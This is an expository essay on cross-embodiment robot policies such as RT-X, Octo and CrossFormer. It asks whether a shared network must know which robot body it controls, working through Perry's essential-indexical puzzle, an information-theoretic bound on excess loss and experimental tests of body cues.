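# Cross-embodiment robot policies: must one network know which body it controls?

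## How one network comes to drive many different robots

A robot policy is a function that turns a robot's observations into commands for its motors. In most current research, this function is a neural network that takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs numbers that specify the next movement. A cross-embodiment policy is a single network that controls robots of different embodiments with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A robot's embodiment is its physical make-up: its joints, the rigid links between them, gripper, sensors and motors. The same weights may therefore move a light table-top arm in one laboratory and a much heavier arm in another, although the two differ in reach, strength and camera position.

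When one network drives several robots, its commands must be adapted to each body, because a command that lifts a cup on one arm may do something quite different on another. It is not obvious whether the network needs some kind of knowledge of which robot it is driving, or whether engineers can make the adjustment outside the network. In a related debate, philosophers have argued for decades over whether a person who acts needs a belief about herself, or only a suitable connection between her thoughts and her body.

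### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

*Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a robot as acting in a loop. Sensors measure the body and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller computes commands, and actuators (mostly motors) apply them to the body. New measurements then inform the next decision. The model that selects the action is called the policy, and everything it outputs passes through machinery that engineers built around it.

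Researchers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, usually by steering the robot by remote control, while a computer records the sensor readings and the command at each moment. Training then adjusts the network's weights until, given the recorded readings, it outputs something close to the recorded command. In reinforcement learning, there is no demonstrator. The robot, or more often a simulation of it, tries out actions, a scoring rule rewards good outcomes, and training makes the rewarded actions more probable. RT-X, a pair of models from 2023, was trained by imitation, so the models learned to reproduce whatever numbers the demonstrators' equipment recorded, in whatever conventions each laboratory used.

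Robot demonstrations are slow to collect because each one occupies a person and a robot in real time. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) observed in *Open X-Embodiment* that laboratories conventionally trained a separate model for every robot, every application and even every environment. The largest collections of robot data were a fraction of the size of the standard datasets in vision and language. No single laboratory was likely to close that gap, but many might do so together if one network could learn from all their robots.

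### From camera image to motor command

O'Neill and colleagues assembled a dataset of more than one million trajectories from real robots, where a trajectory is one recorded run of observations and commands. It pools 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and covers 22 embodiments, from single arms to two-armed and four-legged robots. The data is spread unevenly across these robots. The Franka, a common research arm, appears in the most datasets, but the xArm and Google's own robot account for the most trajectories because they appear in a few very large datasets. The RT-X models were trained on data from only nine manipulators (robots that handle objects), because the collection kept growing after the experiments had begun.

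These robots have different numbers of joints, and their controllers accept different commands. O'Neill and colleagues handled this with what they call coarse alignment. They took one camera view from each dataset and resized it to a common resolution. They also converted every robot's actions into the same seven numbers, which describe the end-effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. Three numbers give its position (x, y, z), three give its orientation (roll, pitch, yaw) and one gives how far the gripper is open. Depending on the dataset, the numbers can instead be the rates at which these quantities change.

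When a WidowX, a small arm that appears in the mixture, is instructed to put a cup on a plate, its camera delivers an image at each control step. RT-1-X, the smaller of the two models at 35 million parameters, keeps the 15 most recent images. An image-recognition network processes each image, a language encoder turns the instruction into a list of numbers, and intermediate layers use that list to adjust the image processing. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, converts the resulting 81 tokens, or lists of numbers, into an action. The action is eight whole numbers, each identifying one of 256 bins. Seven bins describe the movement, and the eighth indicates whether the task is over.

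RT-2-X, the larger model, produces the same kind of output in a different way. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model already trained on images and text from the web. It generates each action as text, in the form of a string of integers.

Before training, O'Neill and colleagues rescaled each dataset's actions separately, so software outside the network must undo that rescaling to turn a bin into a physical movement for the robot in use. Suppose, with invented figures, that forward movements ran from −5 to +5 centimetres per step in one dataset and from −1 to +1 in another. Bin 192, three quarters of the way up the scale, then moves the first robot 2.5 centimetres forward and the second half a centimetre. The robot's controller turns that displacement into joint motion, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats between three and ten times a second.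 RT-1-X ran on a computer beside the robot, while the robot queried RT-2-X in the cloud.

Two features of this design matter more than the rest. The inputs that O'Neill and colleagues describe are images and an instruction, with no label for the robot and no readings from its joints. In symbols, training fits

$$p_\theta(a \mid I, \ell),$$

the probability of the recorded action *a* given the recent images *I* and the instruction *ℓ*, where *θ* stands for the weights. No term for the robot appears to the right of the bar. And yet the right *a* depends on the robot, in ways that rescaling does not remove. O'Neill and colleagues left the coordinate frames unaligned, so the direction that counts as positive x in one laboratory need not be positive x in another. They also let the numbers keep their original sense, which could be an absolute position, a relative displacement or a velocity. They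 draw the consequence themselves: "the same action vector may induce very different motions for different robots."

A network without a robot label had to output positions for one machine and velocities for another. O'Neill and colleagues add that the camera views still differed a good deal between datasets, in both camera placement and camera properties. A network could use those differences to tell the datasets apart, though they did not test whether theirs did.

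### What RT-X achieved in 2023

In 3,600 trials on six robots, O'Neill and colleagues compared RT-X with the model that each dataset's creators had built for their own data, and with RT-1, which has the same architecture as RT-1-X but was trained on a single dataset.

Pooling data from different robots helped where data were scarce. RT-1-X beat the dataset creators' own models on four of five small datasets, which included tasks such as routing a cable and opening a door. Its mean success rate across all five was 50% higher than both theirs and RT-1's. Because RT-1 and RT-1-X share an architecture, the extra robots' data are the natural explanation for the gain over RT-1.

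Where data were plentiful, the small model did worse when trained on data from many robots (RT-1-X) than on data from one (RT-1). On Google's robot, RT-1 succeeded in 92% of trials and RT-1-X in 73%. On the WidowX, RT-1 scored 40% at Stanford and 30% at Berkeley, while RT-1-X scored 27% at both. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because 35 million parameters were too few to learn such a varied mixture. They also write that RT-1-X did worse here than the dataset creators' own model, but their WidowX figures show 27% for RT-1-X and 13% for the creators' model. The 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X scored 91% on Google's robot, and 50% at Stanford and 30% at Berkeley on the WidowX. It clearly beat RT-1 only at Stanford and otherwise performed about the same.

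The most telling experiment tested whether skills could transfer from one body to another. O'Neill and colleagues gave Google's robot tasks with objects and movements that were missing from its own data but present in Bridge, a dataset from the WidowX robot. They called these emergent skills. They ran a separate test with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments.

| Model | Past images | Robot data in training | Emergent skills | Unfamiliar objects and scenes |
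|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 55B | none | Google's robot only | 27.3% | 62% |
| RT-2-X, 55B | none | full mixture | 75.8% | 61% |
| RT-2-X, 55B | none | mixture without Bridge | 42.8% | 54% |
| RT-2-X, 5B | two | full mixture | 44.4% | 52% |
| RT-2-X, 5B | none | full mixture | 14.5% | 30% |
| RT-2-X, 5B, no web pre-training | two | full mixture | 0% | 1% |

Adding the other robots' data raised success on the emergent skills from 27.3% to 75.8%. Without Bridge, success was 42.8%, so much but not all of the gain came from the WidowX data. Pooling did not improve performance on unfamiliar objects and scenes, where the web data had already helped the network generalize. The network transferred skill at particular tasks, producing commands that suited a robot on which nobody had demonstrated those tasks. The experiment does not show how the network did this.

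The five-billion-parameter model scored 14.5% when it saw only the current image and 44.4% when it also saw two past images. The model may have used this short history to work out which arm it was controlling, since the past images show how the arm has been moving, and the way an arm moves is a clue to which arm it is.

The figures do not support that much. The emergent-skills test used one robot, so the network had no second body to distinguish from the first. Past images are useful for simpler reasons, since they show which way an object is sliding, what the gripper has just covered and how far the task has got. They also raised the score on unfamiliar objects and scenes from 30% to 52%, as one would expect of a general aid to perception. The larger model reached 75.8% without past images, so it did not need them to infer whatever a successful policy must know about its body. The inputs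 that O'Neill and colleagues describe also leave out past commands, so the images can show that the arm moved two centimetres, but the network has no direct record of how far it was told to move. A better test would run the same weights on several bodies and check whether history helps more when the current image does not make clear which body the network controls.

O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study robots that were new to the network or robots with very different sensors and motors, and that they offer no criterion for when data from one robot will help another.

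By late 2026, both the amount of training data and the range of bodies had grown enormously. Xiaomi (2026) pre-trained a model on 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, made without a robot, before adding robot data. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, built a corpus of simulated demonstrations on about 800,000 computer-generated arms. Their policy succeeded in 63.0% of trials on arms that were not in its training data, compared with 17.8% for a version of the VLA π0.5 trained on the Franka. General-purpose models now compete as well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no fine-tuning on robot data, reached 74.8% in an Nvidia simulation where the best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). On Fan and colleagues' unfamiliar arms, however, it reached only 41.1%, compared with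 64.7% for their own policy.

### The shopper with the torn sack

The question of whether such a network must know which body it controls resembles a puzzle about human action. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him about it. As he circled a tall counter, the trail grew thicker, but he could not catch up with the shopper. When he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, he stopped and straightened it.

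Perry had believed from the beginning, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He was that shopper, so in one sense the belief was about him, and it kept him walking. He stopped when he came to believe something he would have put as "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no other way of picking himself out explains the change. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and that assumption brings back the "I". A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in the store" has the same problem. It could also fit nobody, if he had shaved and forgotten, even though his belief that he was making a mess would still be true.

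Perry adds a variant with mirrors at the ends of the counter. In one of them he sees a man with a leaking sack, does not recognise himself, points and says that *he* is making a mess. He now has a true belief about the right person, whom he can see, but he responds by walking faster.

"I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who says them, where and when. The essential-indexical thesis holds that only the kind of belief people express with such words can explain some actions. Its critics include Cappelen and Dever (2013), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* surveys the critics' objections. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) denies ever having meant that an agent needs an inner word "I" to act.

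In Perry's supermarket example, his arms were pushing his own cart the whole time. His nerves and muscles determined which cart moved, so he needed no belief about himself to select it. But he didn't know that the cart needing attention was the one he was pushing, because his evidence was a trail on the floor that anyone could have left. A network would be in a similar position if its camera showed two arms, one with a jammed gripper, and the right command depended on whether the jammed arm was the one it controlled. This difficulty doesn't arise in an ordinary trial with only one arm in view.

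Perry also describes two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They believe all the same sentences in it but disagree about which lake is in front of them. Similarly, two robots that run the same weights share everything learned in training. If the same instruction requires different commands on the two robots, the difference must come from the input each network receives or from how its output is processed afterwards.

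### Which body, and what could settle it

"Which body" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one of them may leave the others open.

"Which body" can mean the individual machine. O'Neill and colleagues tested their models on one WidowX arm at Stanford and another at Berkeley. A command sent to the wrong arm fails even if every number in it is correct.

"Which body" can mean the kind of machine. The two WidowX arms share a design, so a policy could usually treat them alike without harm, but treating a WidowX like a Franka might well cause problems. The kind of machine determines the arm's reach, its number of joints and, in RT-X, the dataset whose conventions the commands must follow. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that one arm may be unable to reach a position that another reaches easily.

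"Which body" can also refer to the machine's present condition, such as a worn gear, a slack cable or a heavy mug in the gripper. Condition can change from one minute to the next while the individual robot and its kind stay the same. It can also differ between two machines of the same design. RT-2-X scored 50% on the Stanford WidowX and 30% on the Berkeley one. Wear might account for some of that gap, but so might lighting, the camera or chance.

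A common mistake is to treat evidence about the kind of robot a network controls as evidence about which individual robot it controls. If a network's internal activity differs between a Franka and a WidowX, that is evidence about kind. With two Frankas present, it would not reveal which one the network was driving, just as Perry could see the man in the mirror clearly without realizing that he was looking at himself.

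Several things could carry the information that makes a command fit its body, whichever sense is at issue.

Wiring is everything engineers set up between the network and the robot: which sensors feed the network, which motors it drives and how software converts its numbers. In RT-X, this includes the choice of camera view, the rescaling for each dataset and the link from the cloud to a particular arm. Wiring alone can determine which individual robot the network controls. If the engineers had routed RT-2-X's output to the arm on the next table, that arm would have moved.

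Many current systems put more into this layer. *CIALLO* (2026), a paper on sharing skills between manipulators, lists the usual arrangements for pooling robots: action vectors padded to a common length, separate modules for each embodiment, and robot-specific input stages that feed a shared trunk. In Nvidia's GR00T 2, a recent case, small specialised modules turn a shared plan into motor commands for the particular machine, according to the news report *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). When an engineer selects the module, the shared part of the network does not have to.

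An input cue is a feature of the ordinary observations that happens to reveal the body. The most obvious cue is the gripper's appearance. The camera angle or a table that appears in only one laboratory's recordings could also serve, though these are features of the dataset more than of the robot. Engineers can also supply the information deliberately, and to the network a supplied label is a special case of a cue because it is another set of input values. They can provide a body label, which only names the robot through a text prompt, an ID number or a learned tag, or a body description, which gives physical properties such as joint limits, link lengths or a graph of how the joints connect. *DyPES-VLA* (2026) classifies cross-embodiment methods by where the robot-specific part enters the model, and contrasts a common action space with a largely shared policy that receives information about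 the body separately.

In self-identification, the network infers the properties of the body it is driving from past commands and their effects. If commands to move two centimetres keep producing movements of one and a half, the arm is weak, loaded, or not the arm it appeared to be in the picture. Of all the carriers, this one is best suited to changes in the body's condition that nobody has noticed or recorded in a label. Unlike the others, it needs a record over time of commands and their results, so it provides no information until the arm has moved.

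In a working system these carriers overlap, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. Fan and colleagues give their policy a description of the body in the form of a graph of the arm's joints. When they trained a version without the graph, success on unfamiliar simulated arms fell by only 5.1 percentage points. They conclude that the camera images and joint readings partly reveal the body anyway. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence for any one carrier, because another may be supplying the same information.

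## When a shared policy needs to know its body

Success rates also don't measure how much a policy loses when nothing identifies its body. Standard information theory gives the exact amount for a policy that learns by imitation.

For a moment drawn at random from the pooled demonstrations, *O* is the observation (everything the network receives at that moment), *E* is the body, and *A* is the expert's command. *E* can stand for the kind of robot, the individual machine or its present condition, and the derivation is the same for all three.

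### The cost of leaving the body out

A policy that received *E* as an input could do no better than match the expert for that body, *p(a | o, e)*. Without *E*, the best it can do is match the average over bodies:

$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_e p(e \mid o)\, p(a \mid o, e).$$

The mixture weights each body's expert by *p(e | o)*, the probability of that body given the observation. If a network fits the pooled data well enough, its outputs will match the mixture, whether or not it computes *p(e | o)* as a separate step.

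Log loss measures how far a policy falls short. If the policy gives probability *q(a | o)* to the command that the expert chose, the loss is log 1/*q(a | o)*. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 0 bits for a command the policy was certain of and 1 bit for a command to which it gave a probability of one half. The average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{q(A \mid O)}\right] = H(A \mid O) + \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(p(\cdot \mid O)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid O)\big)\right].$$

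*H(A | O)* is the uncertainty about the command that remains once the observation is known. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The mixture is therefore the best policy without *E*, and its loss is *H(A | O)*. By the same reasoning, the best policy with *E* has a loss of *H(A | O, E)*. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

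$$I(A; E \mid O) = H(A \mid O) - H(A \mid O, E) = H(E \mid O) - H(E \mid O, A) \le H(E \mid O).$$

So the minimum excess loss can never be larger than the remaining uncertainty about the body. With eight equally likely bodies and an observation that reveals nothing about which one is in use, this minimum is at most 3 bits. An actual network may do worse than the minimum because it has too few parameters or too little data.

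*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives an argument for measuring the cost this way. It requires that the value a loss function assigns to extra information not increase when the data are processed. When the quantity to be predicted has at least three possible values, only conditional mutual information meets this requirement, up to a scale factor. With two possible values, other measures also qualify. For other losses, such as squared error, one can still subtract the best achievable loss with the extra information from the best achievable loss without it, as *On the Monotonicity of Information Aging* (2024) does in its general definition.

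The excess is zero if the observation reveals the body, through a distinctive gripper or a label among the inputs. It is also zero if every body consistent with the observation calls for the same *A*, which is whatever the network has to output. *SPACE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to output the displacement that the end-effector should make, and a small fitted model outside the network converts it into a command for the particular arm. The network's output can then be the same for two arms that need different commands to make the same displacement. Moving a conversion out of the network in this way can remove the network's need for information about the body. RT-X left the coordinate frames unaligned, so its network still needed some of that information.

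According to *Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics* (2026), many navigation policies output normalised waypoints and leave each robot's controller to follow them. This can be a drawback, because the planner does not account for how the particular robot moves.

Many cases fall between these two. An observation has to separate only those bodies that need different commands. Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, make the general point that a robot with a task must distinguish which action to take, which can require much less than tracking the state of the world. If ten arms differ only in whether they accept positions or velocities, with five of each, the network only has to tell the two groups apart. For two identical arms at separate tables, the excess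 is zero, and the cable determines which one moves. Identical robots that share a task may still need different roles, which is why multi-agent systems often add an agent label.

*What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) uses a similar argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that the network needs separate weights for each embodiment. If a network represents a human hand's view and a robot's view of an object identically, a shared deterministic decoder must output the same action for both. That action will be wrong for at least one of them when the two move differently. The argument supports only the weaker claim that the body must affect the network's computation somewhere before the output. A label fed into the shared decoder would be enough.

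If the policy also receives a history *H* of past observations and commands, the excess becomes *I(A; E | O, H)*. This is at most *H(E | O, H)*, which is never higher than *H(E | O)* and is zero when the history reveals the body. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) frames its problem this way. The body's parameters are hidden when the robot is in use, so a separate module estimates them from a short window of observations and actions and passes the estimate to the policy.

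### Two arms and one image

Suppose two arms are equally common in the training data and produce the same image. To reach the cup, one needs the command +1 and the other needs −1, perhaps because its motor is mounted the other way round. Given only the image, the two commands are equally likely, so *H(A | O)* is 1 bit. Adding *E* determines the command, so the excess is the full 1 bit.

What the robot does depends on how the policy was trained. If training minimises squared error, the expected loss of output *a* is

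$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 = a^2 + 1,$$

which is smallest at *a* = 0. Neither arm moves, although no expert ever gave that command. Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Transformers*, show the same effect with simulated demonstrations that go either left or right around a block, where a squared-error policy outputs zero. In *ABC* (2022), expert actions clustered around −1 and +1, and ordinary imitation predicted −0.07.

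A policy that samples from the mixture outputs +1 or −1 and is right half the time. If it samples again at every step, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. If it samples once and keeps the result, it succeeds in about half of all attempts.

Better sampling helps when several actions would work, but it doesn't identify which arm a policy controls. Shafiullah and colleagues group actions into clusters, sample a cluster and then apply a learned correction. In a simulated task of pushing two blocks into two squares, their policy succeeded in 71% of runs, while the squared-error policy never did. The arm in that task may start with either block, but in the two-arm case only one command suits the connected arm. A policy can therefore represent both possibilities perfectly and still lose the full bit.

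Some sampling policies also produce commands between the two. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) studied policies that turn random noise into actions. If the map from noise to action is too smooth, it cannot give substantial probability to many widely separated actions. To cover them all, it must change sharply in places or give some probability to actions in between, which no expert took. Something similar may happen when inputs conflict. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the VLA π0.5 often halted early when the movement it had learned to associate with a word clashed with the scene. The paper's hypothesis is that the opposing signals cancelled to a velocity near zero. That conflict was about the task, but a conflict about the body could plausibly have the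 same result.

Now add a coloured sticker that identifies the arm correctly 90% of the time. The remaining excess is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bit}.$$

The squared-error policy now outputs +0.8 or −0.8. The arm makes 80% of the correct movement nine times in ten and moves the wrong way the rest of the time.

Two such observations are better than one if their errors are independent. Each multiplies the odds by nine, so two that agree give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 98.8%. They agree 82% of the time. When they disagree, the policy is back to even odds. The excess averages about 0.26 bit across the two cases. Two consecutive pictures of the same misleading sticker are not independent, because the sticker causes the same error in both.

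An average can also hide large differences between robots. If the stickers are removed and one arm supplies 90% of the data, the average excess is again 0.47 bit, but it is only 0.15 bit on the common arm and 3.32 bits on the rare one. Robot datasets are often this lopsided, so a policy with a low average loss can still regularly send a rare robot the wrong way.

### Low loss, success and caution

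Log loss measures how well a policy predicts the expert, but succeeding at a task may require more or less than accurate prediction. If the body matters only during grasping, which takes one step in a hundred, one bit of excess loss at that step adds only 0.01 bit to the average but could make half the attempts fail. *TemporalFlow-VLA* (2026) reports how changes to a policy's history affect its training loss, and warns that this is "not a proxy for online success". Information about the body also doesn't make every target reachable, as Gao and colleagues point out.

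In other cases the excess overstates how much the policy needs to know its body. Operators in one laboratory may pick up mugs by the handle and those in another by the rim. If each laboratory has its own robot, this difference adds to *I(A; E | O)*, even though either grasp would work on either robot. The policy needs to know its body to imitate the right operator, but it could pick up the mug without knowing.

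A cautious policy can also serve several bodies tolerably well without information about which one it controls. Suppose a gripper is 10 centimetres from a cup. One arm moves exactly as far as commanded, and another one and a half times as far. A policy that always commands 80% of the remaining distance it observes moves the first arm 8 centimetres and the second 12. Either way, the gripper is 2 centimetres from the cup after one step and 0.4 centimetres away after two. A policy given information about the arm would have reached the cup in one step.

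This method fails on the arms that need +1 and −1, because any command that moves one closer to the cup moves the other further away. A fixed rule with visual feedback can work for bodies that move different distances in response to the same command, within limits, but not for bodies that move in opposite directions.

Imitating pooled demonstrations does not by itself produce this caution, since the mixture reproduces what each expert did. Reinforcement learning can produce it through domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies properties such as mass, friction and motor strength during training. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained over widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe across the whole range, and so behave conservatively even on the standard robot.

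*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) measured the effect of randomisation on a four-legged robot. The trotting policy reached 1.1 metres per second without randomisation and 0.9 with it, both in simulation and on the physical machine. Randomised pacing policies coped better with delays, but the real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so this robustness had no use, and the policies generally did worse in other respects. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) likewise describes randomisation as prone to producing over-conservative policies, and discusses estimating the hidden parameters from a history of observations instead. How useful that estimate is depends on how much speed or precision the task requires.

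### Testing each carrier

To find out which source of information about the robot's body a trained policy depends on, an experimenter can falsify one source and keep everything else the same, including the weights, the scene, the instruction and any random noise.

| Carrier | What the experimenter changes | Result if the policy depends on it | What no effect would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | How outputs become motor commands | The first output stays the same but the robot moves wrongly | The task tolerates the error, or later outputs correct it |
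| Input cue | The look of the robot, masked or swapped for another's | Outputs shift towards those that suit the pictured robot | The policy ignores the cue, or another carrier outweighs it |
| Body label or description | The label names a different robot | Outputs suit the named robot for as long as the label stays false | The policy ignores the label, or another carrier outweighs it |
| Self-identification | Past commands and effects come from a different robot | Outputs suit that robot at first, then recover | The policy ignores the history, or uses it for something other than the body |

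These tests differ from retraining a network without one of its inputs, which shows whether the remaining inputs can replace it. *DyPES-VLA* retrained its policy without the text that describes the robot and the data source, and success fell by at most 0.5 percentage points. That result doesn't show how much the original network relied on the text, because a network may depend heavily on a label that it could have learned to do without.

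Lee and colleagues raised a controller gain, which sets how strongly the arm responds to a command, to 1.5 times its training value. This in effect changed the output conversion. A policy that outputs control commands had succeeded in 98% of trials at the training gain, but at the new gain the arm reached too far and missed the box every time. This policy received a camera image and the gripper's current position, so it had the feedback that the cautious policy in the example relies on, but it had learned from demonstrations at a single gain and did not compensate. The policy that outputs displacements, with a converter fitted to the new gain, succeeded in every trial.

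To test which cues a policy uses to identify its body, swapping a cue is more informative than masking it, because a drop in performance may only mean that the picture is unfamiliar. *Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* (2025) trained a policy on one simulated arm and tested it on another, where success fell to zero. When the robot's body was masked out of the images, the change of arm made little difference. The commands specified positions in space that meant the same for both arms, so the policy did not need to identify the arm, but the new arm's appearance still made it fail. A better test would swap the appearance of two robots that are both in the training data and check whether the outputs move towards the commands that suit the robot in the picture.

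Tests also need to separate cues that always occur together in training. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* did this for instructions by recombining familiar objects and positions in pairings absent from training. GR00T-N1.6, a VLA from Nvidia, grasped the correct object in 100% of trials when the instruction used "top" or "bottom", but in 5% when it used "red" or "blue". The word "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was. A similar test for the body would place one laboratory's robot at another laboratory's table to see whether the policy responds to the robot or to the table.

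*CIALLO* tested its codec, a network that compresses recorded commands and then reconstructs them, with false robot labels. Each robot's label is a learned list of 128 numbers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average reconstruction error was 0.008 with the correct label. The error rose to 0.045 when the compressing stage received another robot's label, to 0.191 when the reconstructing stage did, and to 0.165 when both did. The codec clearly depends on the label, and not just as a code that the two stages must share, because giving both the same false label should then have left the error low. But *CIALLO* compared the outputs only with the original robot's commands, so the test does not show that a false label produces the right commands for the robot it names.

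History is the hardest source of information about the body to isolate because, like the past images in RT-2-X, it is useful for much besides identifying the body. In *DexFormer 2.0* (2026), a grasping policy for robot hands, removing the memory lowered success on held-out embodiments from 51.2% to 24.5%, but this doesn't show whether the memory had helped by identifying the hand. A policy may also use its history only to copy its latest actions, a failure that *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) tries to prevent.

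*ReRead* (2026) uses a more careful design, comparing the true history with several substitutes, including a blank, copies of the present moment, the history in the wrong order, and the history of another run of the same task. Copies of the present keep the amount of input constant, so a drop in performance with them cannot be caused by blank input. To test self-identification, the substitute history should come from a different robot doing the same task.

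The informative result is then whether the policy recovers. *RecastVLA* (2026) started a policy with a memory built up during an unrelated task and let the memory keep updating. In its example run, the robot was unstable at first and then recovered. A policy that identifies its body from experience should behave similarly when it starts with another robot's history. In the two-arm example, two false readings create odds of 81 to 1 in favour of the wrong arm. Two true readings bring the odds back to even, and two more make them 81 to 1 in favour of the right arm. New readings don't automatically correct a false label, so its effect should last unless the policy learns to distrust it.

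If the gripper's appearance and the label are each enough to tell the policy which body it controls, masking only the gripper has no effect, and neither does removing only the label. Testing them separately would miss both. The experimenter has to remove both, or make them conflict by showing one robot and naming another. Removing both can also remove information the task needs. After Fan and colleagues dropped the graph of the arm's joints, they also removed every camera except those on the wrist, and success fell by a further 36.8 percentage points. The missing cameras had shown the arm, but also the table and the objects on it. A conflict between picture and label keeps the table in view, and if the two robots need different commands, the experimenter can tell from the output which cue the policy follows.

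## What the connections outside the network settle

Pictures and labels can only influence a policy as inputs. After the network produces its output, software and controllers adjust it to the robot, and the network doesn't need information about that adjustment. The same weights can therefore produce suitable commands for two robots without distinguishing between them.

### From a number to a distance

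Training usually works better when all of a network's targets are of similar size, so many policies output numbers between −1 and 1. Software then has to convert each number into a physical quantity. If *u* is the output, and *low* and *high* are the ends of the range that one robot's demonstrations covered, a simple conversion is

$$a = \text{low} + \frac{u+1}{2}\,(\text{high} - \text{low}).$$

An output of *u* = 0.5 is three quarters of the way up the scale. For a robot whose demonstrations ranged over ±2 centimetres per step, it means −2 + 0.75 × 4 = 1 centimetre. For one with a range of ±10 centimetres, it means −10 + 0.75 × 20 = 5 centimetres. O'Neill and colleagues used this kind of conversion for RT-X.

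During training the formula runs backwards and turns recorded movements into targets:

$$u = \frac{2(a - \text{low})}{\text{high} - \text{low}} - 1.$$

Rescaling each robot's movements can remove the network's need for information about the body, but it can also create that need. If the second robot does the same job at five times the scale, its 5-centimetre movements and the first robot's 1-centimetre movements both become 0.5, and one output serves both. But if each gripper is 1 centimetre from a cup and the two images look alike, both robots should move 1 centimetre, which is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The same command in centimetres would have worked for both, but the network must now output different numbers, so it needs some way to tell the robots apart.

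The range also depends more on the demonstrations than on the machine. Two laboratories with identical arms will have different values of *low* and *high* if one operator moved quickly and the other cautiously.

### Slots and output heads

Rescaling doesn't help when robots need action vectors of different lengths. One solution is padding, where engineers make the vector long enough for the robot that needs the most numbers, say 14 for a two-armed machine. For a single arm that needs seven, they fill the other seven entries with zeros. In training, a mask marks the entries that count, so errors in the padding have no effect. When the policy runs, the single arm's software reads its seven entries and discards the rest.

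*Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) lists π0 and RDT-1B, a model for two-armed robots, among the policies that use padded vectors with slots for each robot. How much the network must still distinguish depends on how engineers assign the slots. If the third entry always means the left elbow, the assignment prevents robots from using that entry for different quantities. If each robot fills the vector from the left, the third entry may be a height on one robot and an elbow angle on another, and the network has to distinguish the two.

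Another solution is an output head, a small final module that turns the shared network's internal numbers into an action. In *Octo*, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) used only one head for a policy trained on 800,000 episodes from many arms. They could do this because they kept only datasets whose actions were changes in the end-effector's position and orientation. They also converted every gripper to the same convention, 1 for open and 0 for closed.

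That head did not fit ALOHA, a two-armed robot that takes six joint positions and a gripper position for each arm, or 14 numbers in all. Ghosh and colleagues added a new head and fine-tuned the policy on about 100 demonstrations. The fine-tuned policy uncapped a marker pen in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 20% for a policy trained from scratch and 50% for one built on a pretrained image encoder. Because fine-tuning changed the whole network, the result does not show that a new head alone would have been enough.

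In *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning*, Doshi, Walke and colleagues (2024) built their policy, CrossFormer, as one network with four heads from the beginning. They trained it on 900,000 trajectories from 20 embodiments.

| Head | One action | Actions predicted together | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single arm | 7 numbers: change in end-effector pose, plus the gripper | 4 | 5–15 |
| Navigation | 2 numbers: a waypoint relative to the robot | 4 | 4 |
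| Two arms | 14 joint positions | 100 | 20 |
| Four legs | 12 joint positions | 1 | 20 |

Each head serves a class of robots, so the WidowX and the Franka share one. In the evaluations, Doshi and colleagues chose the head for each robot. The input contains placeholders for all four heads, always in the same positions, and each head computes its action from its own placeholders.

Doshi and colleagues explain that without the fixed positions, the model would have to infer the embodiment from its observations just to output the right type of action. They add that an arm with only a wrist camera can produce images similar to those of a navigating robot, so a model without fixed positions might need a prefix naming the embodiment. CrossFormer's shared layers may still carry information about the kind of robot, since only the legged and two-armed machines supply joint readings. But the network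 does not need that information to choose between a waypoint and 14 joint angles, because a person has already made that choice.

Doshi and colleagues' test with a Tello quadcopter relies on the same arrangement. The training data included no quadcopters, but the navigation head outputs waypoints that a quadcopter can follow. Those waypoints have only two dimensions, so the team kept the quadcopter's height constant. They ran one trial in each of three locations, which is little evidence of how reliably it works.

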